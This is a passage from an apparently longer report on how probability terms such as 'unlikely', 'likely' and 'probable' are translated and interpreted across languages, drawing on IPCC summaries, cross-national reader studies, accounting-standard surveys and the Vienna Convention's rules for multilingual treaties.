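Harris and colleagues proposed 不大可能 (*bú dà kěnéng*), which inserts "greatly" between "not" and "possible" and means roughly "not very likely". They used it for "unlikely" in their main comparisons and dropped the IPCC's term from their second study.

Replacing 不可能 with 不大可能 would have the advantage, which they do not discuss, of leaving the other terms unchanged. The lower half of the scale would then run from "not very likely" through "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" to "almost impossible", which is the right order even for someone who has never seen the footnote. Only measurement can show whether readers would place 不大可能 between 0 and 33%.

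The Japanese government translated the terms differently. Japanese is not an official UN language, but it shares many written characters with Chinese, including those for *kěnéng*. *気候変動 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2022) is a provisional translation by Japan's science ministry and its Meteorological Agency, which note that it is not an official IPCC version. It translates "unlikely" as 可能性が低い (*kanōsei ga hikui*), "the possibility is low", and "likely" as 可能性が高い, "the possibility is high".

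This wording treats possibility as a quantity that can be high or low, so translators don't have to negate it. Adverbs intensify "high" and "low" in the same way. "Very unlikely" is "the possibility is very low", and "extremely unlikely" is "the possibility is extremely low". Only the last grade, 0–1%, changes pattern, to a phrase meaning "almost cannot be", which fits that range. In paragraph B.1.2, the possibility of exceeding 2°C is "extremely low" in one scenario and "low" in the other, so readers can tell which is safer without the footnote.

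Chinese can form the same expression, and the Chinese summary already does. In a later passage on "low-likelihood, high-warming outcomes", the translators wrote 低可能性, "low possibility", in one place and 小概率, "small probability", in another. They evidently had no difficulty expressing a low likelihood when the English was a compound noun, and the fixed term caused problems only where the scale prescribed it.

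A Chinese scale on the Japanese pattern would be more regular, but it would replace most of the existing terms, whereas adopting 不大可能 would replace only one. "The possibility is low" may also direct the reader's attention differently from "unlikely", since it names the possibility before calling it low. Smithson, Budescu and others, whose experiments Harris and colleagues cite, found that English-speaking readers disagree most about the negative terms, so a wording without negation could also help in languages other than Chinese.

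### The case for keeping the term

The IPCC can fairly reply that it has told Chinese readers what 不可能 means. The footnote defines it as 0–33%, and anyone who applies that definition to paragraph B.1.2 will get the intended probability. Technical documents may define ordinary words in unusual ways, as lawyers and mathematicians often do. The other terms on the scale also help readers, because adding "very" or "extremely" to 不可能 would be pointless if it already meant zero probability.

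The definition protects specialists far better than casual readers. It is on page 5 of the Chinese summary and the finding is on page 15, so a minister's speech or a news report is likely to quote only the finding. Special definitions also work best when a word's ordinary meaning is vague. "Likely" can be narrowed to "at least 66%" without contradicting ordinary English usage, but "impossible" already has a precise meaning, and a range that reaches 33% contradicts it.

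Consistency is the better argument for keeping 不可能. A researcher who compares the Chinese reports of 2007 and 2021 can treat the word as the same grade in both. If the IPCC had switched to 不大可能 in 2021, some readers would have taken the softer word to mean that scientists had become less sure, even where the assessed probability was unchanged. Any later switch could mislead readers in the same way.

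A note in the first report with the new wording could largely prevent this by printing the old and new terms side by side with their common range. The disruption would happen once, whereas a misleading term can mislead new readers of every report. Keeping the old terms also preserves the mismatch between languages, because Chinese and English readers would each see the same word across editions but still be told different things. The argument for consistency is also weakened by the inconsistency of the 2021 translations. The Arabic text uses three different phrases for "very likely" within a few paragraphs, so an announced correction to one Chinese term would be a small disturbance.

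The argument from consistency does not apply to a body that has not yet issued any findings. Such a body could choose 不大可能 or "the possibility is low" from the start. If its inspectors found it "unlikely" that a state had broken an AI agreement, a Chinese version with 不可能 would clear the state, while the English would still allow up to a one-in-three chance of a breach.

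## How readers in different countries interpret the same terms

Comparing texts can show that 不可能 is the wrong word for "unlikely", but researchers have to ask readers for numbers to find out how they understand a correctly translated term. Two teams of psychologists have done this across countries with the IPCC's own terms. One found that the public misunderstood the terms in the same direction in every country studied, while the other found that Chinese readers misunderstood them considerably more than British readers did. How much this matters to a translator depends partly on how the gap between languages compares with the differences among people who speak the same language.

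### A common pattern in 25 samples

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) collected almost 11,000 valid responses from members of the public in 24 countries, using 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One sentence predicted that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability and gave the lowest and highest values they thought the sentence was meant to convey.

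The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two formats. One group read the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with the likelihood scale in a separate table. The other group saw the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Because assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups' answers should come from the format.

In every sample, people took the sentences to express probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, a pattern called *regressive reading*. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority read the heat-wave sentence as the IPCC meant it, and the vast majority put the probability at around 70%.

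Budescu reports how often the estimates fell within the IPCC's range for each term.

| Term | IPCC range | Estimates within the range: scale in a separate table | Estimates within the range: range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

In the first format, participants with the table gave answers inside the ranges for "unlikely" and "likely" only slightly more often than chance. Each range covers about a third of the scale, so numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 would fall inside it about a third of the time. Participants' answers leaned consistently towards 50%, which shows they were not guessing, but the table did little to bring those answers into the range.

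Printing the numerical range beside the word roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme terms and raised it by 6 to 10 percentage points for the other two. Participants also distinguished the terms better and gave narrower ranges for them. Most importantly for translation, interpretations in different languages became more similar. This makes sense because "greater than 90%" leaves much less room for variation between languages than any word for "very likely".

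Most estimates still fell outside the stated range. For "very likely", 63% did so even though "greater than 90%" was printed in the sentence. Vocabulary cannot explain these mismatches. Some participants may have skipped the brackets, and others may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the intended meaning. Careless answers also pull an average towards the middle, because an estimate of a 95% probability can be 60 points too low but only 5 points too high. Part of the regressive reading in these surveys is therefore probably unrelated to word choice, and a better translation would not remove it.

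Readers can underestimate high-probability terms and overestimate low-probability ones, bringing opposite terms close together. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives average estimates from Budescu's research of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", but doesn't specify which of several surveys they come from. These averages are 21 percentage points apart, compared with at least 80 on the IPCC scale.

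### British and Chinese readers

In the student experiment that exposed the mistranslation of "unlikely", Harris and colleagues also gave the seven English terms to 110 students at University College London and compared their answers with those of the 84 students in China. The groups were well matched. Both consisted of first-year psychology students with a median age of 19, and about one in six people in each group was male. The comparison used 不大可能 as the Chinese term for "unlikely". Neither group saw the IPCC's ranges or a sentence about the climate.

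The Chinese students gave "likely" (可能) a median of 50%, "very likely" (很可能) 70% and "virtually certain" (几乎确定) 86.5%. The IPCC's minimums for these terms are 66%, 90% and 99%. The students also gave "about as likely as not" a median of 50%. If an international body reported that a breach was "likely", many of these readers would take this to mean that the evidence was evenly balanced.

A difference between two universities might reflect who studies there, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people in Hyde Park, London, and 105 in Quancheng Park in Jinan. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were again 50% and 70%, and the median for "virtually certain" was slightly lower than before, at 80%.

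| Measure | London students | Jinan students | London park | Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of estimates from 50% (percentage points) | 32 | 20 | 24 | 19 |
| Participants who put all seven terms in the IPCC's order | 37% | 6% | 20% | 9% |
| Participants whose estimates all fell within the IPCC's ranges | 4 people | none | 1 person | none |

Estimates further from 50% are generally better here, because most of the scale's terms stand for probabilities far from the middle. The Chinese students also disagreed more among themselves. For a typical term, the middle half of their estimates spanned 26 percentage points, compared with 13 for the British students, although this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

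To pass the ordering test, a participant had to give seven different numbers in the right order. Somebody who answered 95% for both "likely" and "very likely" would fail, even though 95% lies within both of the IPCC's overlapping ranges. So the low pass rates do not prove that most people confused the terms. But the British and Chinese participants took the same test, and the British passed it more often in both experiments.

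British readers did worse than Chinese readers on the low-probability terms. The Londoners in the park put "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" closer to 50% than the people in Jinan did, and the Londoners' answers for the low-probability terms varied more. Significantly more of the Jinan participants placed "very unlikely" within the IPCC's range. One woman in London said she would choose a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded very positive. The Chinese term for that grade, "almost not possible", is harder to misread in this way.

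These answers also weakened the overall result. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and education, the difference between the two parks in average distance from 50% was no longer clearly significant. It was clearly significant again when they left out "very unlikely". The Chinese disadvantage is therefore best established for the terms above 50%, where the medians were too low in both experiments.

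Education is unlikely to explain the disadvantage, since 83% of the people surveyed in the Jinan park had a degree or equivalent, compared with 54% in London. The Londoners' native language is a bigger uncertainty. The published method describes them as UK participants but mentions no check of their native language, so some may not have been native English speakers. The study also surveyed people in only one city in each country. Harris and colleagues believe the results reflect a general difference between the UK and China, but acknowledge that random sampling would make this more certain.

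### What 可能 covers

The word *kěnéng* (可能) may itself explain the low Chinese medians. Harris and colleagues cite a 1999 study by the psychologists Lai-Yin Lau and Rob Ranyard, whose Chinese participants used *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%. Readers therefore cannot infer from the word that the probability is at least 66%. Lau and Ranyard's participants also produced fewer probability expressions in Chinese than in English, which led Harris and colleagues to doubt that a better translation would be easy to find.

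*A discourse-pragmatic functional study of Chinese epistemic markers* (2022) examined 152 uses of *kěnéng* in natural Mandarin conversation and found that speakers often use it to make a statement less assertive rather than to estimate probability. "Probably" can do the same in English. A listener used to hearing *kěnéng* this way has little reason to connect it with a particular number.

In a more recent experiment covering more languages, *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants imagined drawing a tile at random and winning a prize if it was orange. They saw a phrase describing their chance of winning and, instead of writing down a number, coloured squares in a grid of 100 to match it. The Mandarin speakers coloured about 22 fewer squares for 可能 than the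 English speakers did for "probable".

Mandarin speakers gave more extreme answers than English speakers for two other terms. They coloured 13 more squares for 极有可能, the translation of "highly likely", and 14 fewer for 机会渺茫, the translation of "chances are slight". Their answers for 几乎确定, which the IPCC uses for "virtually certain", did not differ significantly from English speakers' answers for "almost certain". These results do not support the idea that Chinese readers pull every term towards the middle.

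Mandarin therefore has words that can convey a high or low probability, and the difficulty seems to lie mainly with 可能 and similar words. This experiment involved a game, and its participants came from the recruitment website Prolific, where a later study noted that relatively few Mandarin speakers are registered. They may differ from the people in the Jinan park. Still, the results are a reason to test other words before concluding that Chinese cannot express "likely".

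The results for Arabic are more encouraging. The translators rendered "likely" as *murajjah*, the adjective the IPCC also uses, and Arabic speakers' answers for it did not differ significantly from English speakers' answers for "likely". The same was true of the negative form and "unlikely". However, with only 50 people per language, the study could have missed a gap of several points. Arabic speakers' answers for the translations of "probable" and "probably" did differ from English speakers' answers, by about 15 and 10 points respectively.

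### Differences within a language and between languages

Kent's colleagues disagreed about a probability phrase in their own language, as readers typically do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, concludes that individuals interpret such phrases fairly consistently but differ substantially from one another, although some studies have questioned the consistency. For example, one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

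The difference between the British and Chinese participants was smaller than the variation among individuals. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the published statistics imply that a randomly chosen British student's estimates would be further from 50% on average than a randomly chosen Chinese student's about 73% of the time. For the people in the parks, the figure is about 59%, where 50% would mean no difference between the countries. In an analysis of both experiments together, adjusted for age, sex and type of sample, country accounted for about 4% of the remaining variation in distance from 50%.

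Spanish and German speakers agree even more closely. Bocklisch, Georg and colleagues (2013), in *Do You Mean What You Say?*, asked 147 German speakers and 21 Spanish speakers to put numbers on 12 expressions. The averages were in the same order in both languages, and most were within two points of each other. The largest gap was for "probable", which averaged 72% in German (*wahrscheinlich*) and 59% in Spanish (*probable*). Within each language, individual answers for that word typically differed from the average by about 14 or 15 points, slightly more than the gap.

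Speakers of two languages can interpret a term similarly and still differ from the IPCC's scale. The IPCC uses *probable* for "likely", with a minimum of 66%. The Spanish average for *probable* comes from a sample of only 21, so the margin of error is wide, roughly 52% to 66%, but most of the plausible values are too low. *Muy probable*, the IPCC's "very likely", averaged 86%, also below its minimum of 90%. The averages for the negative terms were within the IPCC's ranges, at 14% for *improbable* and 9% for *muy improbable*.

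It is less clear than the student results suggest that Chinese speakers vary more than others. Rakotondravony and colleagues also reversed their task by showing people a partly coloured grid and asking them to choose a phrase for it. Mandarin speakers used the fewest different phrases per grid, about 8 on average, and Arabic speakers used the most, about 11. For a grid with 40 orange squares, the Mandarin speakers chose 7 different phrases and the Arabic speakers 15. People may agree on which word to use for a given probability and still disagree about what probability a given word means, especially if the word covers a wide range.

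The gap between countries can still matter even though country explains only a small share of the variation. Individuals interpret the terms differently in every language version, but colleagues who read the same text can discover this by talking to each other. A gap between languages is harder to notice because it shifts a whole readership in one direction. If most officials in one capital read "likely" as even odds, they will not discover the problem by talking among themselves, because they agree.

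### Why the two studies emphasise different things

The findings of Budescu and colleagues and Harris and colleagues are compatible, because an effect can have the same direction in every country but differ in size. Budescu and colleagues concluded that the pattern was stable across countries, meaning that readers everywhere interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended and that printed ranges helped everywhere. Harris and colleagues found that British and Chinese participants both interpreted the terms this way, but the Chinese participants did so more. The 25-sample survey by Budescu and colleagues also implies that interpretations differed between languages, since printed ranges made them more similar.

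The methods may also have affected how large the differences appeared. In the 25-sample survey, even people in the words-only format had the IPCC's table, which could have nudged readers of all languages towards the same numbers. The British and Chinese participants had only the word. Their answers are a better guide to how people interpret a finding quoted in a newspaper without its footnote, while the 25-sample survey is closer to how people interpret it with the report open.

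People who read the terms in English, the language in which the scale was written, also often misunderstood them, and only 37% of the London students put them in the correct order. Neither study therefore supports the view that translation is the main obstacle to understanding the IPCC. A perfect Chinese translation might bring Chinese readers up to the British level, but many of their interpretations would still fall outside the IPCC's ranges. A difference between the versions is still a problem for a body that has to convey the same strength of finding to two governments, even if both governments underestimate the probability.

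### Separating translation from culture

Readers in two countries can interpret the same term differently for two reasons. The translated word may have a different everyday meaning from the original (a translation effect), in which case another word might remove the difference. Or people in the two countries may respond differently to uncertainty in general, whatever word they read (a cultural effect).

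Harris and colleagues say that their experiments do not distinguish differences between the words from differences between the populations. The British participants read English and the Chinese participants read Chinese, so the word and the population changed together. The 25-sample survey has the same limitation because participants were randomly assigned a format but could not be randomly assigned a native language or country. Numbers brought interpretations in different languages closer together, but that finding does not separate the two explanations either, because a printed range could reduce both kinds of difference.

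Some older research suggests that culture affects how people think about probability. Wright and Phillips (1980), in *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking*, found that people raised in Asian cultures generally made less fine distinctions between degrees of uncertainty than people raised in Britain. Culture made more difference than religion, occupation or sex. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking*, which compared students in Britain, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia, reported a similar difference that the number of probability expressions in Indonesian did not explain. Lau and Ranyard (2005), in *Chinese and English probabilistic thinking and risk taking in gambling*, found less probabilistic thinking among Chinese than English participants in a sample of 120 gamblers and non-gamblers.

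Some of the Mandarin results fit the idea that people may think about uncertainty in coarse categories. Someone who mainly distinguishes "almost certainly not", "maybe" and "almost certainly" would put 可能 near 50% and the strongest terms near 0% or 100%, which is roughly what the grid experiment found. But the ordinary meanings of the words could produce the same answers without any difference in how people think. The older studies also date back several decades, and their broad categories, such as "Asian", include people with very different languages and schooling.

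The grid experiment shows how much a translator's choice alone can affect the result. Three translators for each language independently translated the 18 English expressions. All three agreed on eight expressions in French and eight in German, but on only three in Arabic and one in Mandarin. For eight expressions, the Mandarin translators gave three different translations. The researchers consulted native speakers, who suggested that several Chinese phrases can be used interchangeably for both "probable" and "likely".

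The translators also tried to keep "probable" and "likely" distinct, since both were on the list. In French, they translated "probable" as *probable* and "likely" as *possible*. French speakers coloured about 20 fewer squares for *possible* than English speakers did for "likely". In German, the gap was 26 squares for *möglich* ("possible"). These gaps probably reflect the choice of a weaker word rather than French or German caution. The IPCC's French version uses *probable* for "likely", so the gap of 20 is weak evidence of how the French read its reports.

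Researchers can better separate the effects of language and culture by holding one of them constant, for example by giving people from different cultures the same English text. Mohd Salleh, Gardner and colleagues, in *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, did this with Chinese and British accounting students at UK universities and found no significant difference by native culture or language. This is some evidence against a purely cultural explanation. However, Chinese students who chose to study in English abroad may have picked up British usage, so they are a poor guide to readers in China.

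Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the same people in two languages, with 45 bilingual participants for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard trivia questions and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers had sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong expressions of certainty, based on ratings by people who reported an advanced command of the language.

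Participants relied more on the answers in Japanese than in English at every strength of phrase, and so gave less weight to the Japanese hedges. For weak and moderate phrases, reliance in French and German did not differ significantly from reliance in English. Because the same people answered in both languages, the Japanese result cannot come from comparing different populations. But bilingual people may bring different expectations to each language, such as how often a polite speaker hedges. The results therefore show that language matters, but they do not separate a word's meaning from the customs around it. This part of the study also measured participants' willingness to rely on an answer, not the probability they assigned to it, and did not include Mandarin.

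A fuller design compares three groups: English speakers who read the English term, German speakers with good English who read the same term, and other German speakers who read the German translation. Translation cannot explain a difference between the first two groups, and culture cannot easily explain one between the two German-speaking groups. Doupnik and Richter used this design with accountants in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* and found effects of both translation and culture. A similar experiment with the IPCC's terms in Chinese would show how much changing the wording could achieve.

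### Lay readers and missing context

Most participants in these studies were students, park visitors and online volunteers, who had little reason to learn a likelihood scale and nothing that depended on their answers. An official who works with IPCC reports has the table, colleagues to ask and time to look things up, so may come closer to the intended ranges. But officials in a hurry may also rely on the ordinary meaning of a familiar word, and surveys of the public cannot show how often that happens.

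The research also covers the UN languages unevenly. Several studies examined Chinese, but the Spanish sample was tiny, and none of the smaller comparisons between languages included Russian.

Readers can assign different probabilities to the same word depending on context. Harris and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. People also adjusted for how common they thought the event was. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports that "very likely" averaged 84% across health studies, compared with around 70% for the IPCC's sentence on heat waves. The participants and methods differed, so the subject matter may not account for the whole gap.

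The lack of context therefore limits what can be predicted from the British and Chinese experiments. Harris and colleagues suspect that adding climate sentences and the IPCC's table would not have changed their main conclusions, but they did not test this. A breach finding would add influences that are absent from statements about heat waves or prize tiles. Readers might take "likely" to mean a higher probability because the accusation is serious, while officials of the accused state might take it to mean a lower one because they may find a violation by their own government almost inconceivable. Two delegations could then disagree about the strength of a finding even if they had read it in the same language.

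## How accountants read translated thresholds

The experiments with the general public leave open whether training would help people interpret probability words as intended. Accountants are a good test, because they use such words to make decisions. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes its International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in English, and many companies apply them in translation. *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015), a study by staff of the Australian and Korean standard-setting boards (AASB and KASB), reports that by late 2015, 116 jurisdictions used the standards for all or most listed companies and similar organisations. The standards contain about 32 terms of likelihood, including "probable", "highly probable", "virtually certain" and "remote". Each sets a threshold for whether a company must record or disclose something.

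### One lawsuit, two sets of accounts

Suppose a supplier sues a company for €10 million, and the company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 60%. Under IAS 37, as quoted in the IASB's *Reconsidering the probability recognition criterion* (2006), the company must record a liability, called a provision, if a past event has created an obligation, it is "probable" that the company will have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. If nobody disputes the obligation or the amount, the decision depends on whether a 60% chance is "probable".

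An accountant who takes "probable" to mean over 50% records the €10 million as a loss, while one who takes it to mean over 75% only describes the lawsuit in the notes to the accounts. If the company had otherwise made €30 million before tax, it would report €20 million in the first case and €30 million in the second, on the same evidence. If the chance of paying were "remote", the company could leave the lawsuit out of the notes as well.

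The accountant who used 50% is right, because the IASB defines "probable" as "more likely than not". But the word had another professional meaning even in English. Better Regulation's *Terminology* (2020) reproduces the IASB's explanation of a related standard, which the IASB wanted to align with an American one. The American standard used "probable" for a sale that was "likely to occur", so the IASB used "highly probable" in its own version to avoid giving "probable" two meanings within IFRS.

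### American and German accountants

Davidson and Chrisman compared English and French expressions of uncertainty in the international standards in 1993, and in Canada's own standards in 1994. Doupnik and Richter believed their later study was the first to question professional accountants in more than one country. They asked American accountants and German-speaking auditors to put probabilities on 16 English expressions or their German translations. In the main comparisons, 109 German speakers answered in German and 62 in English.

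For "virtually certain", Doupnik and Richter found that the effects of culture and translation cancelled out. Americans put it at 91.75% on average, German speakers who read it in English at 86.24%, and German speakers who read the translation, *so gut wie sicher*, at 91.87%. This is a good result if the two versions only need to convey the same probability, though the translator probably did not plan it. Replacing *so gut wie sicher* with a phrase that German speakers considered an exact match for the English could have widened the gap between how Americans and German speakers read the two versions.

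Doupnik and Richter found eight significant differences between Americans who read English and German speakers who read German. They attributed six to culture alone, one to translation alone and one to both, although the six involved only three English expressions. The two groups did not differ significantly on "probable", whichever of its two German translations the German speakers read. Doupnik and Richter concluded that culture had a wider effect than translation, and considered it the more serious problem. They suggested that standard setters might have to avoid vague expressions altogether if other countries showed the same pattern.

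The translator's choice still mattered for "no longer probable", which accountants use to decide when to cancel a provision. The German text had three translations of the phrase, which German speakers interpreted differently. Doupnik and Richter found that only *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* matched the Americans' understanding of the English.

The Americans' answers may also reflect their training. Most of them told Doupnik and Richter that they were unfamiliar with the international standards and never used them, so they may have had the American definitions in mind. The researchers also excluded people who gave "unlikely" a higher probability than "likely", assuming that they had misunderstood the task, but some of these people may have been confused by the words themselves.

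In a 2004 study, Doupnik and Richter placed the expressions in accounting contexts and found that the Germans were usually more conservative, including in how they interpreted "probable". A conservative accountant is quick to record losses and slow to record gains, and so may accept a lower probability for a liability than for an asset. The consequences of applying a probability term can therefore affect how a professional interprets it.

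### Australian and Korean accountants

The Australian and Korean boards ran a larger survey in 2015. According to the AASB's *Summary of Preliminary Analyses*, 197 Australians and 464 Koreans had responded by the time of the first results. They were auditors or "preparers", who draw up companies' accounts. For each of 14 terms, they gave the lowest and highest probability it could stand for, first on its own and then in a passage from the standards. The Koreans could choose their language; 244 answered in Korean and 220 in English.

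The table shows the average midpoint of these ranges for seven terms that respondents saw alone, with auditors and preparers combined.

| Term | Australians reading English | Koreans reading English | Koreans reading Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Highly probable | 87% | 82% | 90% |
| Reasonably certain | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Probable | 72% | 61% | 78% |
| Possible | 50% | 58% | 36% |
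| Unlikely | 22% | 27% | 22% |
| Remote | 8% | 14% | 9% |

The final report reached similar conclusions, according to IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016). Disclosure Hub's *Eye of the beholder* (2016) quotes the boards' news release, which highlights "probable", a term for which Korean accountants set a significantly higher threshold than Australian accountants did.

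In a case like the lawsuit, whether an accountant records the liability depends on the lowest probability they count as "probable". On average, the Australians put it at about 60% and the Koreans who answered in Korean at about 68%. With a 65% chance of losing, a typical Australian would record the liability and a typical Korean would not. Both figures are above the 50% in the IASB's definition, so a loss with a 55% chance could go unrecorded in either country.

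This is strong evidence that expertise does not remove the problem, although some respondents may have given the everyday meaning of "probable" because they saw the word without the standard they would consult in practice. But when the survey put the word in a passage about liabilities from IAS 37, the gap between the countries grew from six points to nine, as the average midpoints fell to 62% for the Australians and 71% for the Koreans.

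The accountants agreed with one another little more than untrained people do. An Australian auditor's midpoint for "probable" typically differed from the group's average by about 14 points, and a Korean auditor's by about 11, compared with 14 or 15 for ordinary German and Spanish speakers. Most of the 162 people who added comments told AASB and KASB that the terms were hard to interpret, and some asked for percentages in the standards.

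### Merged and split terms in Korean

The Korean standards use one phrase, 가능성이 높은, for both "probable" and "likely". This does little harm, because the Australian accountants also put both words at about 72%. The standards also use one phrase for both "virtually certain" and "reasonably certain", which is a more serious problem because the Australians put those terms 11 percentage points apart. As a result, a rule that requires reasonable certainty is stricter in Korean than in English.

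The translators also used two Korean phrases for "remote". In a passage about assets, Korean accountants read one (희박하다) as a 10% chance. In the passage on whether to disclose a liability, they read the other (아주 낮다, "very low") as a 27% chance, while the Australians' average for "remote" was 11%. A Korean company with a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit might therefore leave the lawsuit out of its notes. The second phrase may not be the cause, however, because Korean accountants put an almost identical expression, also meaning "very low", at between 10% and 15%. Something else in the passage may have confused them.

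Context also affected how the Koreans interpreted the phrase for "probable" and "likely". They put it at 75% in a passage about intangible assets and 58% in one about assets that have lost value. This 17-point difference is larger than the gap between Koreans and Australians on "probable".

The Korean results are encouraging for one possible repair to the Chinese IPCC scale, which is to base it on high and low "possibility". The Korean phrase 가능성이 높은 literally means "possibility is high", and its first word is the Korean form of the Chinese 可能性. The Japanese translation of "likely" follows the same pattern. Korean accountants took the phrase to cover about 68–88%, which lies within the IPCC's range for "likely", and "possibility is low" to cover about 13–31%, within the range for "unlikely". Chinese readers might respond differently, but these figures show that such a scale can work in a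 neighbouring language, at least for professionals.

### Reading in a second language

The Korean answers suggest that what Doupnik and Richter called culture may be an effect of reading in a second language. Koreans interpreted 11 of the 14 terms significantly differently in Korean and English, and for all 11 the average was further from 50% in Korean. Koreans who read English were also clearly closer to 50% than the Australians for nine terms. Doupnik and Richter found a similar pattern among 31 German speakers who answered in both German and English. Eight pairs of expressions differed significantly, and in all eight the German expression was given the more extreme probability.

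People may interpret probability words more cautiously in a foreign language. If so, comparing Americans with Germans who read English measures the effects of both culture and using a second language. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) supports this explanation. In two experiments, one of which tested the same people in both languages, using a foreign language changed how participants interpreted accounting expressions and reduced bias in their probability estimates.

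Accountants who chose the English survey may have differed from those who chose the Korean one, which could explain part of the Korean pattern. Such differences cannot explain the German results, because the same 31 German speakers answered in both languages. Thérond, Alexander and colleagues also questioned the same people twice, in French and English, and found that their interpretations varied between the languages. But interpretations also varied in a control group that used only one language, so some of the variation is ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency alone would be unlikely to make all eight German expressions more extreme.

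An official who reads "very likely" in English as a second language may get a weaker impression than a colleague who reads a good translation. A body that issues a finding only in English and expects foreign officials to work from it would avoid translation errors, but not this difference between readers.

### How the IFRS Foundation controls translations

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, owns the copyright in the standards, so it can set conditions for translating them. It allows one official translation per language. A review committee of accounting experts who are native speakers agrees on translations for key terms. The translators use these terms throughout, and the committee checks the result. The IPCC, by comparison, has relied on volunteers for such checks.

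The official translation process began in 1997, under the IASB's predecessor. According to AASB and KASB, the Korean board translated the full set of standards word for word under its copyright agreement with the Foundation, invited public comments on the draft and completed the text in November 2007. That text still contained the merged and split terms. None of these studies compares translations made with and without such controls, so they do not show how many other faults the process prevented.

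A single official version prevents a company from choosing the more convenient of two translations. A fixed list of terms could also have prevented the three German versions of "no longer probable", provided that it included that phrase. But translators using a fixed list will repeat any poor choices in it, and experts cannot tell by comparing two texts that readers will interpret a term as meaning 78% instead of 72%.

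Some of the faults begin in the English text. Finding 32 distinguishable terms in Korean is harder than finding seven. AASB and KASB recommended that the IASB use fewer terms, consult linguists who know the standards, and ask about translation problems while drafting. Asking then would leave time to change the English, which the IPCC's translators cannot do. But fewer terms would not settle every difficulty. When the IASB proposed "more likely than not" as the threshold in a separate project, a few respondents still wanted guidance on applying it, according to the IASB's *The recognition threshold*.

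The Foundation also does not control the reports that companies write and translate themselves. In *Impaired translations*, Nobes and Stadler (2018) studied how the term "impairment", a fall in an asset's value, was translated in 19 versions of a standard, and then examined translated company reports. They advise translators of annual reports to consult the terms in the original regulations as well as the report itself. A journalist translating a sentence from an international finding needs the same advice, and is less likely to have the official terms at hand.

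### From thresholds to findings

Accountants estimate a probability from the facts of their own case, then ask whether the word covers it. If they misunderstand "probable", they still know that the lawyers put the risk at, say, 60%. Readers of an international finding have to infer from a word like "likely" what probability somebody else had in mind, and if they misunderstand it, they usually have no figure of their own to correct them.

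The surveys still apply quite well to multilateral findings, because they asked accountants to turn words into numbers, as readers of a finding must. They are weaker evidence about company accounts, since they did not examine whether Korean and Australian companies record similar lawsuits differently. A colleague, auditor or regulator may correct an accountant's interpretation before it affects the published figures, while an official who misreads a finding may not be corrected.

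The comparison is closest where an agreement makes a consequence depend on a probability word, such as a right to demand an inspection once a breach is "likely". Each government would then use its own intelligence to judge whether a breach was "likely", much as an accountant judges whether a loss from a lawsuit is "probable". Two governments that both estimated a 65% chance of a breach could disagree about whether the right applied, because one took the word in its language version to mean at least 60% and the other took the translation to mean at least 68%.

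## Which language version counts, and how earlier findings fared

If two governments apply a threshold differently because their language versions differ, someone must decide which version counts. International law has a rule for multilingual treaties, but it does not cover inspection reports or scientific assessments. Published findings on a chemical attack in Syria and on the origin of COVID-19 show what can happen to a probability word when there is no such rule and no likelihood scale.

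### Treaties with several authentic texts

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, and its Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language. An *authentic text* is a language version that has legal force in its own right, rather than as a translation. Many UN treaties have six, one in each official language. *Article 37*, a page in an online guide to the UN Watercourses Convention on shared rivers, explains that none of the six has superior authority. The Vienna Convention has only five, because Arabic was not yet an official UN language in 1969.

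Article 33 gives every authentic text equal authority, unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one text prevails if the texts diverge. This holds even if the negotiators worked in English and translators produced the Chinese text afterwards. The article also presumes that each term has the same meaning in every authentic text, so a government can ordinarily rely on the version in its own language.

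If a comparison reveals a difference, Article 33 requires the interpreter to look first at the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose (Article 31), and then, if the meaning is still obscure, at the drafting history (Article 32). If a difference remains, the interpreter then adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. The summary in the Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* omits the step under Articles 31 and 32 and goes straight from the presumption to reconciling the texts.

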